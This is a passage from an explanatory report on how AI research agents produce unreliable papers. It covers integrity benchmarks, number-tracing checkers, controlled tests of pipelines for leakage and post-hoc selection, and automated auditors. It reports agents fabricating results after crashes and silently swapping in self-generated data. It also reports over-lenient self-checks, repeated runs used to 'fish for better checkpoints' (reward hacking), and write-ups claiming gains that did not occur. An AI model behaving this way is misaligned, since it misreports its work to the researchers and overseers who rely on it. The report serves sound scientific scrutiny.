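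This argument is sound for relative quality. If reviewers can't distinguish a pipeline's paper from an average workshop paper, the pipeline has matched that standard as reviewers apply it. The available studies also can't show that hidden errors are more common in AI-written papers than in human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues inspected the artifacts of the agents' papers but not those of the 200 human papers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 31% for Claude Code.

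However, matching the average workshop paper doesn't make a conclusion valid. Leakage undermines a test whether a person or a program wrote the code. Reviewers also assume things they can't verify from the manuscript, such as that the author ran the experiments and knows what the code does. A human author can be wrong or dishonest about this, but was present for the work and can answer questions. In the paper on mislabeled data, the writing stage had only plans, code and result files to work from, and it reported an experiment that nobody had run.

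## Papers whose numbers come from the wrong experiment

In the workshop experiment and in many of the 117 papers by coding agents, the manuscript did not match the code or the result files. A benchmark published in October 2026 covers newer models and more papers, and its developers released the files behind every paper. Other researchers have since used those files to trace individual numbers to the runs that produced them.

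### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to build the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The scientists proposed 15 studies that would follow up on their own papers and that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. They also set the conditions for success. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments run on a computer. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Because the scientists supplied the research direction, a weak paper points to poor execution rather than a poor idea.

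Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions. Four agents ran on Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), two on OpenAI's (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), and three on open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and written rules on conduct and grading. It had no time limit and could return to its work for up to five rounds. It had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

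GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times against a list of criteria. Some criteria concern integrity, such as whether every number in the paper traces to a log. A submission with an integrity fault cannot count as valid, whatever its scientific merit. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One of the 21 was also complete, and no submission met all of the scientist's conditions.

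A submission failed the integrity check if it missed even one criterion. Submissions faced about 18 criteria on average and met about 72% of them. If the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria, 31 submissions would have passed. The 114 failures therefore range from papers with one recorded fault to papers with many.

### How the papers depart from the work

Lee and colleagues sorted the faults into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed, which was the fault in Kimi Code's image-recognition paper.

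The researchers also read the run records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at 7. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished. It took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Reusing a list is normal programming practice, and the message was correct for that list. A reader would have to compare the list with the plan to find the missing runs.

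*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed all 540 gradings (four for each submission) criterion by criterion. Submissions most often failed criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it. They failed 52% of the criteria on agreement between paper and code, and 38% of those on tracing numbers. In typical cases, one paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

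Few papers failed the criteria aimed at open cheating. The failure rate was 1% for typed-in results and 5% for selective reporting, such as presenting only the best run.

### One number in three files

A number in a paper can be unsupported in at least two ways. It may be fabricated, meaning no experiment produced it, or misattributed, meaning an experiment produced it but the paper reports it as the result of a different experiment, metric or run.

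Suppose the pipeline in the customer-message example trains its new classifier five times with different seeds. The paper reports an average test accuracy of 0.865 for short-to-long ordering. A search finds this number in three files.

| File | What 0.865 refers to |
|---|---|
| validation.json | Average accuracy on the validation messages |
| test_runs.csv | Test accuracy of the third run alone |
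| training.log | The loss at one moment during training |

None of these entries supports the sentence in the paper. Another row of test_runs.csv gives the real average test accuracy, 0.821, compared with 0.815 for the classifier trained in random order. The paper therefore reports a gain of 0.050 when the actual gain is 0.006. The agent ran every experiment and invented no results, but the paper's conclusion is invalid.

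If 0.865 appeared in none of the files, the agent might have fabricated it. The agent might also have calculated the number while writing and never saved it, or taken it from an earlier publication.

### 256 numbers traced by hand

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 submissions to find out which kind of error was more common. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 came from the source the paper described, 47 appeared in the files only as something other than what the paper described, and six had no source in the files.

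Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 81%.

| What the paper reported | Where the number occurred |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation, a measure of spread, from a different run |
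| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the unconstrained baseline |
| An average over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of the model | The error of another version |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Two members of the research team labeled the numbers without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labeled, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, and gave the same answer for 15. All five changes were toward "wrong source", so the original count of 158 supported numbers may be slightly too high.

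### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious automatic test is to search the result files for each number in the paper. In the example above, 0.865 would pass because it occurs three times. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this test on their labeled numbers, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones (those with the wrong source or no source), depending on the sample.

The test fails because an agent's files contain so many numbers. When the researchers changed the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers (0.4583 would become 0.4590, for example), about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

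This result also weakens the finding that four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. An invented number would often match some entry by chance, and the timer reading in the table is probably such a match. The annotators would have labeled these numbers "wrong source", so the share with that label could be about as high even if agents had invented every unsupported number.

Many of the matching entries closely resemble the claim, which is better evidence for misattribution. If a paper credits a new method with a number that the files list for the baseline on the same metric, copying from the wrong line is a likely explanation. The researchers report only a few matches with unrelated lines, but they don't count how often each pattern occurred.

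### A checker that looks for the source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It extracts numbers from the paper together with the surrounding text or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It ignores code and prose, since a number in a sentence is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
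3. It scores each matching entry by the words it shares with the claim.
4. It repeats the scoring for up to ten nearby values, called decoys, and certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The score is

score = shared words / √(all distinct words × words in the claim)

where "all distinct words" counts the words in the claim and the file entry together. One paper in the benchmark gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contain the value 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scores 0.38, and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result of a model. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker does not certify it.

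Word overlap can still mislead. In the customer-message example, suppose the claim has seven relevant words and the entry in validation.json has five, with four words in common. The score is 4/√(8 × 7), or about 0.53. The checker would probably certify 0.865, because it gives no special weight to the difference between "validation" and "test".

Such mistakes were uncommon in the labeled sample, where 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%) came from the source the paper described, compared with 75% of all labeled results. But the checker can settle only some of a paper's results. It certified an estimated 23% of the results in a sample that the researchers set aside until they had fixed the checker's rules.

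Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, judged the same 211 results. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, more than the checker did, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two work better together. In a test on 129 results, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were supported.

The researchers also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the supported numbers both in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers and in everyone else's. But a checker that finds half of the supported numbers can't certify much more than half of all numbers, so it must find a larger share for the OpenAI agents. This probably didn't show in the labeled sample because so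 many of its numbers were certified. The real gap between agents is probably smaller than the gap in certification rates.

### Uncertified numbers, unsound experiments and a second judge

Many of the numbers that the checker didn't certify did come from the right source, an estimated 57% and 72% in the two labeled samples. The checker often missed them because a sentence contained several numbers, or because another line in a log shared more words with the claim than the right source did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having a person review uncertified numbers instead of treating them as errors.

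An experiment can be unsound even when its numbers can be traced to the right run. In the original customer-message example, the winning version's 86% came from the right run, but it may be due to luck.

Checking the code as well as the numbers would catch some of the remaining faults. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a tool that does both. It first compares each claim with the code, looking for problems such as a method that the program defines but never uses. It then reruns the experiments and compares the new results with the reported ones. Both checks are necessary because code can reproduce a reported number exactly while carrying out a different method from the one in the paper.

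Many projects lack the materials for such an audit. Shen and colleagues started with 188 repositories (folders of code and results) produced by automated research agents, but had to exclude 92. The data or trained models were unavailable for 79 of the 92.

The benchmark's pass rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria that GPT-6 Astra had used. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions, and nobody has determined which was right. Their software and file access also differed, so the model may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

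Each judge also graded work by its own developer's models, and GPT-6 Astra gave itself the highest score of any agent. But Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so favoritism by GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't fully explain their lead. Claude Opus 5.5's extra leniency was greatest for Anthropic's agents, though with 30 submissions this could be chance.

Lee and colleagues validated the official judge against the scientists, who each read three of the follow-up papers. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal. This is good evidence for the scientific grading, but the comments covered only the papers, not the underlying files, so they can't confirm the integrity verdicts.

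### Fabrication and misread results in earlier systems

Fabrication plays a larger role in the evidence from 2025. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from made-up or placeholder data. The paper's statement that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases is based on these ten tasks.

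Judging by the logs, this happened because the agent often generated artificial results when a program crashed or a software component was missing, instead of reporting the failure. It did so even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to favor output that looks complete.

Some of the invented numbers were implausible enough for a human reader to notice. One reviewer objected that random guessing should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The automated judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases than the human reviewers.

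*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, November 2025) describes problems its authors met while building a pipeline. The system starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the paper's method, using Claude Sonnet 4 for programming. Once it has a working version, it tries changes for up to 50 rounds, stopping when one beats the original method. It then runs ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributes, and writes its own paper.

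An automated reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. The developers still warn against using such systems directly for research. Their risk report lists difficulties with interpreting results, citing other work properly and detecting fabricated descriptions. It also warns that a system could learn to raise its review scores without doing better research.

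A number checker is unlikely to catch the first and third of these problems. A paper can report the correct numbers from an ablation and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. It can also describe an experiment that nobody ran and give no numbers to trace, as in the AI Scientist's manuscript on mislabeled data.

### Why these rates are not comparable

| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Result |
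|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks with made-up or placeholder data | 8 of 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine agents from 2026 | Papers with at least one integrity fault | 114 of 135 |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Agents from the same benchmark | Unsupported numbers with the wrong source | 47 of 53 |

All three results lie between 80% and 90%, but they measure different things. A paper with one misattributed number out of 100 fails the integrity check of Lee and colleagues. The third result covers only incorrect numbers, so it describes the kind of error but not how often errors occur. Miyai and colleagues wrote their risk report to document problems that arose during development, not to estimate a rate.

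The samples and the judges differ too. With only ten tasks, the true rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Language models from different years decided which papers had faults, while people labeled the individual numbers. The agents in the newer benchmark also received a real scientist's research direction and working code, and had several chances to correct their work.

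The rates of 80% in 2025 and 84% in 2026 therefore don't show that agents have become less honest. The fall from eight cases of artificial data in ten tasks to two cases of typed-in results in 135 papers is more encouraging, but those categories don't match exactly either. Comparisons within the newer benchmark are safer, because every agent was given the same problems and scored by the same judge. Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11.

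## Controlled tests of two pipelines for hidden choices

A reader who has the files can find a misattributed number by comparing it with its source, but this check won't show whether the pipeline chose an accurately reported result for a bad reason. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published controlled tests for four problems that a finished paper can hide: choosing convenient datasets, leaking test data, choosing a flattering metric, and selecting experiments by their test scores.

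The researchers tested Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist, the system behind the accepted workshop paper. Both ran on their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the AI Scientist's code because Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But some of the behavior depends on design choices that a better model doesn't change, such as which scores the pipeline passes to the component that chooses between experiments.

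### An invented task

A pipeline can do well on a published dataset because its language model was trained on the answers, a problem called contamination. It would also be hard to tell whether a pipeline picked a published dataset because it is popular or because it is easy. To avoid both problems, Luo and colleagues invented a task that, to their knowledge, appears nowhere on the internet.

Each item in the task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule labels every sequence "accept" or "reject", and the pipeline has to develop a program that learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new sequences.

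The rule combines several conditions, and a sequence must meet all of them. A condition can concern how many times a shape occurs, the color at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. For example, if the rule is "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", a sequence with three triangles and a blue fourth symbol gets the label "reject".

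Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and could work out the highest score a legitimate method could reach. This is rarely possible with real datasets. A drawback of the artificial task is that a pipeline might choose more sensibly among datasets that its language model has some information about.

### Choosing the datasets

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, each harder than the one before in only one way: a more complex rule, more kinds of symbols or longer sequences. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the pipeline to choose four. They also listed an accuracy next to each name and presented it as the best earlier result. This accuracy was high for easy datasets and low for hard ones.

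Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. When the researchers removed the earlier accuracies, the share was still 79.6%. Since they had shuffled the list, taking the first four favored neither easy nor hard datasets. It could still bias a real study, because real lists are often ordered, for example by popularity.

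The AI Scientist behaved differently. The researchers had it write 1,000 ideas without running them, and 308 of these named specific datasets. Easy datasets made up 18.0% of the choices, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers repeated the test with the earlier accuracies visible, 350 ideas named datasets, and the share of easy ones rose to 47.1%.

This preference may not help the pipeline. Accuracy is high on an easy dataset, but the earlier result is high too, which leaves less room for improvement. The task instructions may also have encouraged the preference, since they called for datasets that "align with your algorithm's strengths". That phrase was included whether or not the accuracies were visible, so it can't explain the rise by itself.

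A paper based on these choices could report every result correctly and still mislead. If a method works on four easy datasets, a claim that it solves symbolic reasoning is too broad, but readers would need the list of the other 16 datasets to notice the problem.

### A ceiling that exposes leakage

In the second test, Luo and colleagues took a clean dataset and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, turning "accept" into "reject" or the reverse. A program that has learned the exact rule disagrees with every flipped label, so its measured accuracy is 80% when 20% of the test labels are flipped and 70% when 30% are flipped. A program can score well above these ceilings only if it has received information about the test labels.

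The test set had 10,000 sequences, and each pipeline completed 20 runs. In half of the runs the researchers flipped labels only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they flipped training labels as well. They didn't tell the pipelines about the flipped labels, and they presented the ceiling as the best earlier accuracy.

Agent Laboratory stayed at or below the ceiling in 19 of the 20 runs. In the remaining run, it reported 71.0% against a ceiling of 70% because it had used only part of the data. The share of flipped labels varies between subsets (by about two points in a random sample of 500), so the run could have exceeded the ceiling without leakage. In another run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset. According to the logs, it made these substitutions to save time in training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change.

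The AI Scientist also stayed within the ceiling in most runs, but four of its results were far above it.

| Run | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 11 | 70% | 97.48% |
| 13 | 70% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues traced these results, and a fifth that exceeded its ceiling by 0.3 points, to the same kind of substitution. The instructions included a script for loading the full dataset, but the pipeline used a sample of it or generated new data. Luo and colleagues don't specify which happened in each run. Sampling probably doesn't explain the perfect scores, because even a random sample of 50 sequences would almost always contain flipped labels. Data that the pipeline generated itself would contain none, so a program that had learned a simple rule could classify every sequence correctly.

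Programmers often test code on a small artificial dataset before running it on the real one, so the step looks normal. It becomes an error when the paper reports the result as if it came from the real dataset. Some of the AI Scientist's papers didn't disclose the substitution, and their readers would see a new method that reached 100% where the best earlier one had reached 70%.

Luo and colleagues found no case of either pipeline using the test data during training, but their trap can miss weaker forms of leakage. A pipeline that picks the best of many versions by test score gains perhaps a point on 10,000 sequences, so a method that starts two points below the ceiling would still score below it. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, little better than guessing, so the trap would not have detected a gain of that size in those runs.

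### Choosing the metric

The third test offered two metrics that were equally reasonable. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to sequences with more distinct shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = distinct shapes in correctly labeled sequences / distinct shapes in all sequences

Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by the number of distinct shapes it contains. If a program labels a one-shape sequence correctly and a four-shape sequence incorrectly, its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/5, or 20%. Color-weighted accuracy uses the number of distinct colors instead.

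Luo and colleagues then made one metric score lower than the other. In half of the runs, they flipped 30% of the labels of test sequences with all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy most. In the other half, they did the same to sequences with all four colors. For a simple baseline program, the gap between the two metrics was 3.4 points in the first case and 5.0 in the second. A pipeline could make its results look better by reporting only the higher metric.

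Neither pipeline did this consistently. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions mentioned first. It reported only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs where that metric came first, and both metrics in 17 of the 20 runs where color-weighted accuracy came first. The other three runs also reported only shape-weighted accuracy. The researchers had designed that metric to look worse in 10 of the 23 single-metric runs and better in 13.

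The AI Scientist reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and instead used other measures, such as the training loss or metrics of its own. Training loss is a poor substitute because it measures how well a program fits data it has already seen.

The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Forty runs per pipeline are too few to rule out occasional misuse, but the pattern looks more like carelessness than an effort to make the results look better.

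### Selecting experiments by their test scores

The fourth test found the clearest bias. Luo and colleagues had each pipeline carry out research projects on clean data, and took five experiments from every project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score.

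The researchers gave both versions to the component that selects an experiment. A component that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both. For each pipeline, they used 20 projects and repeated every choice ten times.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
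|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the original scores, the AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment. After the reversal, it chose that experiment in 49% of trials. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, but in the same direction.

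The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 independent choices. The shift is still far too large to be chance. A more serious limitation is that the reversed sets are unnatural. In ordinary research, an experiment with poor validation scores seldom has the best test score, and a selector that uses test scores will often make the same choice as one that doesn't. The test shows that both pipelines select by test score, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in their papers.

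### How much the best of many scores is inflated

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the inflation. Suppose a pipeline tries k methods that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. It measures them on a test set of n items and reports the highest score. Each score differs from 70% by chance, and the typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

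For 1,000 items the standard error is 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of several scores is usually too high by chance. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above. The best of 20 methods therefore appears 1.87 × 1.45 = 2.7 points better than it is, and the best of 100 appears 3.6 points better.

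| Test items | Standard error | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.24 points | +3.8 | +6.1 | +8.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | +1.7 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 20 methods to 100 adds less than a point on a test set of 1,000 items. The size of the test set matters more, because using ten times as many items divides the inflation by √10, or about 3.2. On the 10,000 test sequences that Luo and colleagues used, picking the best of five equally good methods would add about half a point.

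The customer-message example had 200 test messages, 20 versions and a true accuracy of about 80%. The standard error was 2.8 points, so the expected best score was 85.3%. The pipeline's winning version scored 86%, which is about what luck alone would produce.

Real scores are rarely independent, because versions of one method often make the same mistakes on the same items. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated scores, 1 for identical ones), the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). On 1,000 items, the inflation from picking the best of 20 falls from 2.7 points to 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.9 at a correlation of 0.9. Picking the best of 20 slight variations of one program therefore inflates the score less than picking the best of 20 different programs. The inflation also shrinks when some methods really are better, because part of the winner's lead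 then comes from quality.

Human researchers face a similar problem when they test many hypotheses and report the one that succeeds. Pipelines make it easy to produce many attempts, and at least one company, Autoscience, relies on this. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, finds it "incredibly useful" to have 100 systems work toward the same goal and take the best results, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. This can be a good way to find a strong method, but the winning method's score is likely to be inflated unless someone measures it again on fresh data.

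### An audit with and without logs and code

In the audit by Luo and colleagues, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for these four flaws with and without logs and code. It judged 200 projects for each flaw and always had the task description and a list of warning signs.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | Flawed projects missed with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
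| Convenient datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 13% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 17% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 22% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the Stanford reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

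For someone who relies on an audit, the important question is how often a paper that passes is nevertheless flawed. Take 100 flawed and 100 sound projects. With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. It would therefore pass 53 flawed and 55.7 sound projects, and

53 / (53 + 55.7) = 49%

of the projects that pass would be flawed. Before the audit the figure was 50%, so a pass conveys almost no information. With logs and code, the auditor flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. It would pass 21.7 flawed and 70 sound projects, and 21.7 / 91.7 = 24% of those that pass would be flawed.

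These percentages depend on the even split between flawed and sound projects. If only one project in ten had the flaw, about 3% of those that passed the fuller audit would be flawed. But about 22% of the flagged projects would have the flaw, so most of the alarms would be false.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each check. If the four checks' errors were independent, a sound project that went through all of them would have a 77% chance of at least one. An auditor this unreliable can help select projects for a person to examine, but a journal shouldn't accept or reject a paper on the auditor's verdict alone.

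Luo and colleagues planted two kinds of flaw by hand, leakage and metric misuse, because the pipelines had produced few or no cases of either. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they didn't, the papers contained no evidence of the planted leakage, so the auditor was bound to do poorly on leakage when it had only the paper.

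The improvements for convenient datasets and post-hoc selection are smaller, at 15.0 and 16.5 points, but probably more representative, because these flaws occurred in the pipelines' own work. The researchers report p-values below one in ten million for all four flaws. Recalculating from the accuracies gives roughly 0.002 and 0.001 for these two, which is still good evidence that logs and code help.

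Post-hoc selection was the hardest flaw to detect with full access, and the auditor missed a third of the cases. The prompt may have contributed, because the version printed in the appendix describes post-hoc selection at length, but the question that follows is whether the paper involves data leakage.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper from an automated pipeline, though they acknowledge that some flaws may never show up in a log. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites their results in support of automatic record-keeping and notes that no major journal requires such records. Mo argues that records matter more for agents than for people, because an agent has no reputation to lose and its explanations may not reflect how it reached a result.

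### Repeated runs in InnovationEval

Agents with newer models have also chosen to report their luckiest results, without a selection component making that choice for them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI. It measures whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that its model has never seen.

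The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which further trains a language model by having it learn from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access. They had to come up with their own ideas, run the experiments and write up the results.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this. The method also seems to have copied earlier work that was available to the agent. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

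Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs. Because training involves chance, the highest score among such repeats can make a useless method look helpful. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized this and continued anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up.

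Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately. This inflates an average more than choosing one run would. Suppose an agent makes 20 equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, where chance moves every score by about 1.45 points. If it chooses the run with the best average, that average will be about 1.35 points too high, because averaging over four datasets halves the effect of chance. If it takes the best score on each dataset, the average will be 2.7 points too high. The four scores may also come from different runs, in which case no single trained model achieves them all.

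Owen and Bye think this behavior was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They leave open whether it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Either way, a write-up that omits the repeats presents luck as progress. The transcripts made the problem easy to recognize, but an agent that repeated its runs without saying why would have been harder to catch.

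Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so for them the test measured execution more than discovery. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any agent by partially reconstructing SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented as its main innovation a change that contributed little to its score. Neither matched the original paper. These results come from a single research problem, and the agents might behave differently on others.

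A test's scoring rules can discourage reliance on lucky runs. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, agents try to train a model to a target error in as few steps as possible. An agent's mean error has to reach the target, and the result has to pass a threshold for statistical significance, so a single lucky run isn't enough. An agent can still pass by luck if it tries many versions and keeps the first that passes.

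## How human researchers reach false findings without cheating

A researcher who runs 20 tests and reports only the best one makes an error that others could find in a complete record of the work. But a p-value can also be invalid when the researcher ran only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how this happens in *The garden of forking paths*, using published psychology studies.

### Many tests and a single test

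Suppose that no effect exists and a researcher runs k independent tests, each with a threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If no real effect exists and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 9.75% for two independent tests and 64% for 20. A researcher who knows how many tests were run can compensate with a stricter threshold.

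The harder case involves only one test. In an example that Gelman and Loken invented, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that Democrats do better with the health-care questions and Republicans with the military ones. Suppose the topic actually makes no difference. The researcher looks at the averages for men and women, sees the expected pattern more clearly among the men, tests only the men, and gets p = 0.04.

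If the women had shown the larger difference, the researcher would have tested the women. When the two groups are equal in size and variability, the larger difference always has the smaller p-value. The one test is therefore significant whenever either group would have given a significant result, and the false-positive rate is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

This is the same rate as for two tests, because the researcher compared both groups by eye before testing one. Adjusted for that choice, the reported p-value of 0.04 should be 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08. A researcher who looked at 20 separate subgroups and tested only the most striking one would have a 64% false-positive rate from a single test.

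Some choices that depend on the data are harmless. If the researcher had tested whichever group had more members, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 5%, because a group's size has nothing to do with luck in its scores. Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because it fits poorly with the others in that sample. In a randomized experiment, dropping the question can't favor a difference between the groups if the researcher decides without knowing who was in which group.

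### Why each step would pass review

In the mathematics example, the hypothesis came before the data. A difference between men and women is plausible, and the researcher can explain a result found only among men by arguing that men are more ideological. If the pattern had appeared only among women, the researcher could have argued that women are more sensitive to context. The test suits the comparison, and the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer with the data and a full record of the work would find no unreported test, because the researcher never tested the women.

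In Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a critic points to other comparisons a researcher could have made. The researcher truthfully replies that they made only one comparison, so they can't have p-hacked (tried analyses until one gave a low p-value). This doesn't answer the criticism.

In this example, a reviewer could ask for the women's results. But a real study involves many more choices, such as whom to exclude and how to classify people who belong to neither party. The reviewer would have to guess which of these the researcher would have made differently with other data.

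Gelman and Loken write y for the data, φ for the analysis choices and T for the resulting test.

| What the researcher does | Notation |
|---|---|
| Fixes the choices in advance and runs one test | T(y; φ) |
| Runs one test, with choices that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) |
| Runs many tests and reports the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) |

Gelman and Loken's "The Garden of Forking Paths" argues that the researchers it criticizes ran one test but made choices that depended on the data. These researchers take the criticism as an accusation that they ran many tests, which they correctly deny. But running only one test doesn't mean that they fixed their choices in advance.

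### A study of red and pink clothing

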